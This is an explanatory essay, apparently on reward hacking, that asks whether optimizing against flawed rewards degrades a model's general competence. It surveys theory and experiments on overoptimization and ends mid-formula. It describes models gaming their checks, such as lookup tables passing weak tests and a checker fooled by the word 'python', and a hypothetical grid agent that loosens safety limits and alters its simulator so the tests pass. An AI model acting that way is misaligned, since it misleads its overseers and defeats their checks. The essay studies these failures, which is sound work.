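# Does optimizing against a flawed reward degrade a model's general competence?

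## What the question asks and how competence is measured

A large language model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model trained heavily to raise it often learns to produce answers that score well without doing the task. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

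The effect of this kind of training on the rest of the model is less clear. If it degrades the model's general abilities, reward hacking might limit itself, because the model could also become worse at cheating. If it preserves or improves those abilities, developers could end up with a model that is both more capable and better at exploiting its score. Researchers have studied this with proofs, controlled experiments and benchmark comparisons, but they don't all define competence the same way.

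### How a model learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually the whole answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The *reward* is a single number assigned to that answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a *reward model* learned from these comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. Finally,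 OpenAI trained the policy to raise the reward model's score on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model replaced human judgment of the policy's answers.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a post-training recipe for open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, an automatic checker. The verifier compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs a program against tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

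One common algorithm for such training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper's main run. The algorithm then turns each answer's reward rᵢ into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Comparing each reward with the group's own average removes the need to train a separate model to estimate the expected reward. If every answer in the group receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

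### A coding model and a weak test suite

Lambert illustrates RLVR with a request for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10. A program that computes the sequence passes, but so does a lookup table of those three answers, which a model could write if it can see or guess the tests.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for this prompt. Two compute the sequence, one is the lookup table, and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing program about −0.77. The lookup table gets the same advantage as each working program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, states more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

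The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises, here the pass or fail result from the three tests. The *true reward*, also called the gold or oracle reward, is the score the designers would give if they could judge every output correctly. In this example, it is 1 only for a function that is right for every input. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended task, as the lookup table does. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It would begin in this example if further training replaced working programs with lookup tables, so that the pass rate rose from 90% to 99% while the share of correct programs fell from 80% to 60%. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization, where the measure itself is wrong, from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples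 but badly on new examples of the same task by the same measure.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as only those cases where optimization degrades the true objective. Hacking then harms the intended task by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The broader definition also includes a model that writes a lookup table only for problems it could never have solved, which raises its proxy reward and leaves its true reward unchanged.

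### How far the outputs have moved

*Optimization pressure* is how hard a procedure pursues a reward. Training steps are one measure of it. Another is the distance between the trained model's output distribution P and the starting model's distribution Q, for which the standard quantity is the *KL divergence*:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)], where the sum runs over all possible answers y

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the trained model gives more of the answers that the starting model rarely gave. If the starting model wrote the lookup table 1% of the time, and the trained model writes it half the time with all other answers scaled down evenly, the divergence is about 1.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to keep the model close to the starting model.

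A reward can also exert pressure with no training at all. In *best-of-n sampling* the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n means more pressure, but the model's weights never change. The outputs can therefore get worse under a flawed reward while the model underneath loses nothing. The usual estimate of the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

The starting model's answers can be placed on a scale from 0 (lowest reward) to 1 (highest), spaced by their probability. A single random answer is uniformly distributed on this scale, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.64 nats for four samples, 5.9 for a thousand, and 10 for 60,000.

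Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which much of the literature had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The expression is close to the true divergence when the samples are unlikely to repeat, or more precisely when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. A pass-or-fail test suite resembles the two-answer case, because extra samples change nothing once one has passed.

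The divergence is only a rough guide to how much competence a model has lost. Beirami and colleagues take a small value to imply that the model has largely kept its capabilities, which seems a fair rule of thumb. But in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) advise against using it to compare the two methods. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially, while other changes add divergence without affecting either reward. The figure also covers only the prompts on which someone computed it, so finding out whether a coding model still translates well requires testing its translations.

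### Three things that go by the name of competence

*Task competence* is how well a model does the trained task as its designers intended. For the coding model, that is the share of its programs that pass a thorough set of hidden tests. *General competence* is how well the model does on tasks outside its training, such as translation or reading comprehension. *Exploit skill* is how well it finds and uses flaws in a reward. One could measure it by giving the model a new, weak test suite and counting how often it passes without a correct program.

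Performance on the trained task and general competence can change independently. A coding model that has switched to lookup tables does badly on the intended task but may translate French as well as ever. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT's answers even though its scores on several public benchmarks fell, a loss of general competence that they called an "alignment tax". Overoptimization by definition involves a fall in the true reward, so evidence of it concerns the trained task and does not show whether general competence has changed.

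Exploit skill is the hardest of the group to classify because it sometimes draws on ordinary ability. Guessing which inputs a test suite contains takes some knowledge of how programmers write tests, and rewriting the test file takes more. Other exploits require almost no ability. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language models acting as judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

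### Lost ability and unused ability

A model may score low after training because it has lost an ability or because it has stopped using one it still has. For example, a coding model that writes only lookup tables fails the hidden tests whether or not it can still solve the problems properly.

Prompting is the simplest way to tell them apart. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined an apparent regression from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, where the newer model was worse at holding back unrequested advice in supportive conversations. GPT-5's average score for restraint rose from 5.91 to 9.32 when it was told to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked, which a single instruction could hardly have achieved if the model had lost the ability.

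Brief retraining is a stronger test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then moved on to 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from those first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies from the end of the new training. The retraining contained none of the tested facts and so could not have taught them again, which means the model must have held them all along.

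Prompting can show that an ability survived, but its failure is only weak evidence that the ability was lost. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained a model repeatedly on the same few hundred maths solutions and then on unrelated material, after which its reasoning broke down. Preventing the model from ending its turn, or adding the word "Wait" to keep it going, recovered less than half of the loss, but five updates of reasoning training recovered nearly all of it. An evaluator who had tried only the prompts would have reported substantial permanent damage.

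Recovery can also be partial. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studied a theorem-proving model that had stopped calling external tools. Retraining on about a hundred examples restored its general function-calling to 94% of the original model's level, but the retrained model recognized when no tool was needed in only 22% of cases, compared with 80% for the original. Even 18,000 examples raised that figure only to 49%.

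Models may also eventually lose abilities they don't use. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on an artificial grammar and then trained them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them in context. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) saw recall of old facts collapse, partly return as training on new facts continued, and then slowly erode. Accuracy measured at a single point therefore can't show whether knowledge is hidden or erased. In all of these training experiments, the models learned from example texts, not rewards. The experiments provide ways to test for each kind of loss, but they don't show which kind a flawed reward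 would cause.

### Worse than what?

The obvious way to judge whether training made a model worse is to compare it with the *starting model*, meaning the model before that training. It can also be compared with a *clean baseline*, meaning the same starting model after the same training with a correct or corrected reward. Invented scores for the coding model show how much the results of these two comparisons can differ.

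| Test | Starting model | After training on weak tests | After training on corrected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coding tests | 40% | 52% | 65% |
| General benchmark | 70% | 66% | 66% |

On the hidden coding tests, the model trained on the weak suite scored 12 points above the starting model but 13 points below the clean baseline. The gain may matter most to someone deciding whether to use the model, but the shortfall measures the effect of the flawed reward. On the general benchmark, both the model and the clean baseline lost 4 points, so the drop came from something the two runs share, perhaps their narrow focus on coding problems. Researchers who compared the model only with its starting point might mistakenly attribute that drop to reward hacking.

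Sheikh's measurements use both comparisons. One pass of unrelated instruction training lowered the score of the model trained on repeated solutions from 95.4% to 86.0%, a loss of 9.4 points from its own start. A comparison model trained on more solutions, each seen once, went from 94.6% to 94.8%, so the extra loss from repetition was 9.6 points. Under a harsher version of the instruction training, the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points depending on the run and the choice of problems. Comparing a single flawed run with a single clean one may therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the size of the effect, even if it gets the direction right.

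### The rival predictions

One view predicts that continued training on a flawed reward lowers a model's general competence below the clean baseline, and that this decline then slows or reverses the growth of hacking.

The opposing view is that models get better at exploiting rewards as their general competence grows. Wang and colleagues assume that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, and they try to explain why. If this view is right, a model in training should keep earning more proxy reward through exploits without becoming less capable at other tasks.

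Reward hacking and general competence may also vary independently. Competence would then depend on factors such as the learning rate, the mix of training data and the strength of the KL penalty, and how much a model hacks would not help predict its scores on unrelated tasks.

These predictions could both be true, because "stronger models hack more" compares different models, while "hacking makes a model weaker" concerns one model over time. A strong model could find more exploits than a weak one and still lose general competence as it trained on them.

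Optimization against a flawed reward limits itself only if the damage it does to the model feeds back into the training. One way this could happen is that the damage reduces the model's ability to earn the proxy reward. Whether it does depends on which skills the exploit requires. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Writing a word takes no arithmetic, so the loss of accuracy didn't reduce the model's reward. An exploit that requires the model to understand and rewrite a test program is more likely to limit itself, provided the training damages those particular skills. If the model has merely stopped using them, the limit would be weak, because a few updates can restore an unused skill.

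A levelling-off in hacking is not enough to show such feedback, because hacking can also level off when the exploit has fully succeeded. Under GRPO, once every sampled program passes the weak tests, all the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the model.

People might also notice the damage and stop the training, but only if they monitor something besides the proxy reward. When a model passes coding tests by writing lookup tables, its pass rate looks like steady progress, so a developer who tracks only that rate has no reason to intervene. Hidden coding tests would expose the lookup tables but not a decline in translation.

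## What proofs and simple models predict

Most theoretical work on flawed rewards examines how the true reward changes as a system optimizes the proxy harder. The result depends largely on how the proxy's errors are distributed, and it is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling.

### Quality plus a random error

Suppose a coding model writes 100 programs for one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Each program's proxy reward is its true reward (its actual quality) plus a random error. True reward and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

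The proxy reward then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winning program's proxy reward averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any given score comes from quality:

E[quality | proxy = u] = u/2

The winning program therefore has an average true quality of about 1.77, and the rest of its score is luck. That is about 0.74 below the 2.51 that a perfect reward would have achieved, but still far better than a random program, which averages 0. With 1,000 samples, the winner's average true quality rises to 2.29. As the number of samples grows, true quality falls further behind the proxy but never declines.

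This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call it "benign". They allow quality and error to be correlated, and prove that the quality of the selected answers keeps growing as long as quality varies more than the error does. They also prove that, as the selection cutoff rises, the correlation between proxy and quality among the answers above it shrinks towards zero. Harder selection can therefore still improve quality when the proxy is almost useless for ranking the top-scoring answers.

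### Errors with a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution. Replacing the normally distributed error with error from this distribution gives very different results.

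| Samples | True quality of the winner, normal error | True quality of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | about 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.77 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | about 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | about 0.03 |

The second error also has a larger variance, which partly explains why its column starts lower. True quality peaks near 0.9 at around 20 samples, and then the error's tail causes it to fall back towards 0, the average for unselected programs.

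This is because a very high score can come from high quality, a large error, or both. If a program has a proxy reward of 10 and errors are normal, a quality of 5 and an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 10, because two large deviations are far more likely than one enormous one. With the heavy-tailed error, the second combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the first. Harder selection then increases the error without further improving quality.

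Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If error and quality are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, then the average quality of answers scoring above a cutoff returns to the average of all answers as the cutoff rises. The "catastrophe" in the title is the loss of everything gained by optimizing. The result can be worse when error and quality are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where quality is low, and optimization drives quality to its minimum.

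A KL penalty does not remove the problem. When rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can greatly raise its average reward by very occasionally producing an extreme answer. For example, an answer that adds 10 million to the reward raises the average by 10 if it appears once in a million attempts. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy can reach any average proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero. They prove only that these policies exist, and say that the outcome of actual training depends on its dynamics.

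Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They sampled scores from two open models, and most of the distributions looked close to normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent, and suggest that dependence explains why the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

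One of their examples shows how the guarantee can fail when the error depends on quality. Quality is again standard normal, but the reward has an error with standard deviation 2 for mediocre programs, those with quality between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Yet a proxy reward of 10 requires either a program ten standard deviations above average or a mediocre program with an error of about 4.5 standard deviations, and the mediocre program is vastly more likely. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of true quality at 0. Working through the calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre programs need a slightly smaller error, but either way true quality stops improving.

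### Bounded rewards can fail too

A reward with a maximum value cannot have a heavy upper tail. If a test suite scores each answer 0 or 1, the ideal KL-regularized policy only shifts probability from the starting model's failing answers to its passing ones. But a bounded reward with more than two possible scores can still lead to overoptimization.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each. The better one has a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has the lowest quality, 0.4, but the highest proxy reward, 0.64. Best-of-n sampling selects the output with the highest proxy reward from n samples. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, mostly because the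 good output replaces the mediocre one. As n increases further, the rare output appears in more batches, and it is selected whenever it appears. From 19 samples on, average quality is lower than with one sample, and by 100 samples it is 0.47.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same rise and fall for problems with right and wrong answers. They assume that scores are normal within each group, that right answers score higher on average (μ), and that wrong answers vary more (σ). A few samples favour the group with the higher average, while many samples favour the group with the wider spread. The best wrong score catches up with the best right score at roughly

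n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²]

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 samples if the averages differ by 1, and at about 3,000 if they differ by 2. The formula gives only a rough crossover, and accuracy can start to drop sooner. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four paths that true reward can take as selection gets harder: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or fall and then recover.

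### When a proxy is safe to raise

These examples assume a particular kind of error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe whatever path the optimization takes. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, and unhackable if no change does.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of rewards is unhackable, because an extra point on the proxy always makes up for the one point the owner might lose in the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy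 than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, half of the time, earns 0.5 on average by either measure. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, averages 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, even though the second earns more true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If a policy can adjust its probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help. If the policies come from a finite list, however, non-trivial unhackable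 proxies always exist.

A language model assigns probabilities to its answers, so the theorem suggests that practically every reward in use is hackable. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the definition counts any reversed pair, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach it. It also counts cases that pose little danger because the policy with the lower proxy reward is wonderful, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what developers worry about, in which the proxy tracks the true reward under the starting policy, but optimizing the proxy produces a policy worse than the starting one.

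### Proxies that leave things out

Many rewards are flawed because they omit something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a list of valued attributes, a proxy that counts only some of them, and limited resources, which force trade-offs among all the attributes.

One example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to 20 when all four are at 5. Shifting more raises the proxy but lowers the total. If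 diversity and well-being can fall no lower than 0, the proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each. By then the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1, while the total has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers total value below any given level. Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or bad state, as is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The optimizer must also continue until the proxy reaches its highest possible value or grows without limit. Stopping the recommender when all four attributes are at 5 gives the best result.

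They also prove that two changes can help. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard without a list of them. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and sacrifices omitted attributes only where doing so raises the proxy.

### Where the true reward turns

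*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

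A two-dimensional example shows how optimizing a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Suppose a policy has coordinates x, which is at most 1, and y, which is at most 3. The proxy reward is x + y and the true reward is x − y/2, so the angle between their directions is about 72 degrees. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which increases x and y equally. At (1, 1), the proxy reward is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. Because x can't increase any further, training can then raise the proxy only by increasing y, which lowers the true reward to −0.5 at (1, 3).

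Both rewards rise as long as the angle is below 90 degrees and training has not reached a boundary. Each boundary forces a change of direction, which may lower the true reward, though a smaller angle makes this less likely. In 30,400 runs on small artificial environments such as grids and trees, Karwowski and colleagues found overoptimization, where the true reward rises and then falls, in 19.3%.

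The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. If the angle is known to be at most θ, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the rectangle, that threshold is about 1.34. The gain is 1.41 on the diagonal and 1 along the edge, so training stops at (1, 1), where the true reward peaks. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops early enough to be safe for every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. If a developer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that training stops before the true reward falls.

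### Catastrophe through competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes. An outcome is an entire future history, such as all the requests, data and logs that a coding agent will ever see. In the paper's model, the agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy that maximizes its expected proxy reward.

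Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. An *uninformed policy* reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. An *uninformed reward* also reflects no knowledge of either, but a capable agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot maximizing the output of a random neural network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume that this second result is much worse than the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two.

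Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent's average result is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

The quantity p is defined for the most attainable outcome. It is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a knowledgeable agent could bring about that outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability ε, slightly above the value obtained from the best uninformed reward. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so must supply something like a contingency plan covering about 1/p outcomes.

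With a threshold of 0.5, an ε of 0.001 and a p of one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A human's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which would be expensive but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the plan must list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out. For D to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, ε would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

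Such rarity is conceivable, since most possible sequences of data are noise. A short rule could exclude most of the noise, but the theorem doesn't allow for one. It assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second theorem assumes that the agent can generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would remain large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. They leave other forms of generalization to future work, although human preferences surely have much of the structure that would make them possible.

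If the assumptions hold, the danger comes from the agent's competence. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. A random agent would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a very capable one could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

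They conclude that limiting capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces good results, and call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem behind it is narrower. If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then no matter how few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure beats the best uninformed policy. The theorem does not show that a given proxy has a suitable level of pressure, or how to find it. It also limits optimization pressure rather than the agent's ability. The agent still has full information about its environment, but a KL penalty keeps it close to the uninformed policies. Developers of language models apply a similar penalty, but they start from a pretrained model that has already learned a great deal about the world, and the theorem does not establish that this model is harmless.

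The assumption of a fixed objective is also doubtful. Developers revise rewards when they notice hacking, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updates can keep optimization useful. Marklund and colleagues accept that fixing an objective in advance is not the best approach, but reply that although a designer can patch any particular failure, there are too many possible failures to exclude beforehand. Patching after the fact works only while mistakes are reversible and the agent does not interfere with the correction. These conditions probably hold for most coding errors, but perhaps not for a blackout.

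Full optimization is an even stronger assumption. Best-of-100 sampling chooses among answers that the model already gives. Reinforcement learning changes the model gradually and can stall far from the best possible policy, for instance once every sampled program passes its tests. Developers also usually freeze a model's weights before deploying it, so it is no longer trained towards any reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the question of when frozen systems are safe is still open. For current models, their theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction of a risk than about its size.

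### An optimizer that never changes

In all of these models, the optimizer keeps its abilities however long it pursues the wrong reward. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. Karwowski and colleagues compute their policies with a standard planning algorithm that treats each state separately, so changing behaviour in one state cannot accidentally change it in another. Marklund and colleagues' agent always finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives. A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that makes it more likely to produce lookup tables could also change how it translates French. None of these models includes updates to shared weights, so they cannot show whether training damages the optimizer.

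When the true reward falls in these models, the system is choosing worse actions. In the example with three outputs, the good answer remains available, and the system would choose it again if someone corrected the reward. In a language model, this would count as losing task competence but not general competence.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model could be extended to general competence by treating translation as an attribute that a coding reward omits and the network's capacity as the limited resource. Continued training would then sacrifice translation for coding reward, but only if the two skills competed for capacity and training went on long enough to use up the spare capacity. A perfectly accurate coding reward also omits translation, so a baseline model trained on it would show the same decline in translation.

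Marklund and colleagues recommend a limit on capability. If training on a flawed reward damaged general competence, the damage might act as that limit, but it would have to reach the skills behind the harmful strategy before the agent had carried that strategy out. The theorems don't imply that it would, so answering the question requires measurements on trained models.

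## Experiments with learned reward models

To find when the true reward starts to fall, researchers must score a policy's answers repeatedly during optimization. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead, and many later experiments have copied their design.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a stand-in for people. Such a stand-in is called the *gold* reward model, and its score counts as the true reward. They collected pairs of answers from the policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized the policy against each small model, by best-of-n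 sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the small reward model selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected an answer about potholes, whose true reward was 0.55. Rewards on single questions are erratic, but the averages over many questions form smooth curves.

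The gold model is a neural network trained much like the proxies, so an answer counts as good if both models overrate it. Human labellers also sometimes choose answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both problems, either of which could make the measured fall smaller than the real one.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the true reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. R is zero at the start. They found that these formulas fit the curves:

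Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. The peak is where the slope is zero:

Best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β and R = α²/4β

Reinforcement learning: α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = βd

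Some invented constants show how the formulas behave.

| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| True reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at about 1,400 samples. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 samples, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the previous step's policy and can move it further from the initial one.

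Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and it probably fails near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

They also suggest that the α term comes from normally distributed error, which cannot reverse the gain, and that the other term, which produces the eventual fall, comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Heavy-tailed error could also produce a fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of it in real reward models.

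### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models produced higher true rewards. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, so small reductions in β have a large effect. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 nats and the peak reward from 1.79 to 2.24.

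Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the true reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized at about the same rate, though they had expected the larger one to do so faster. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and true reward, a measure of how far the policy has exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate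 a reward model deliberately.

A KL penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance from that model, the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds of this, assuming that α and β stay constant and that each round continues from the previous policy:

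R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

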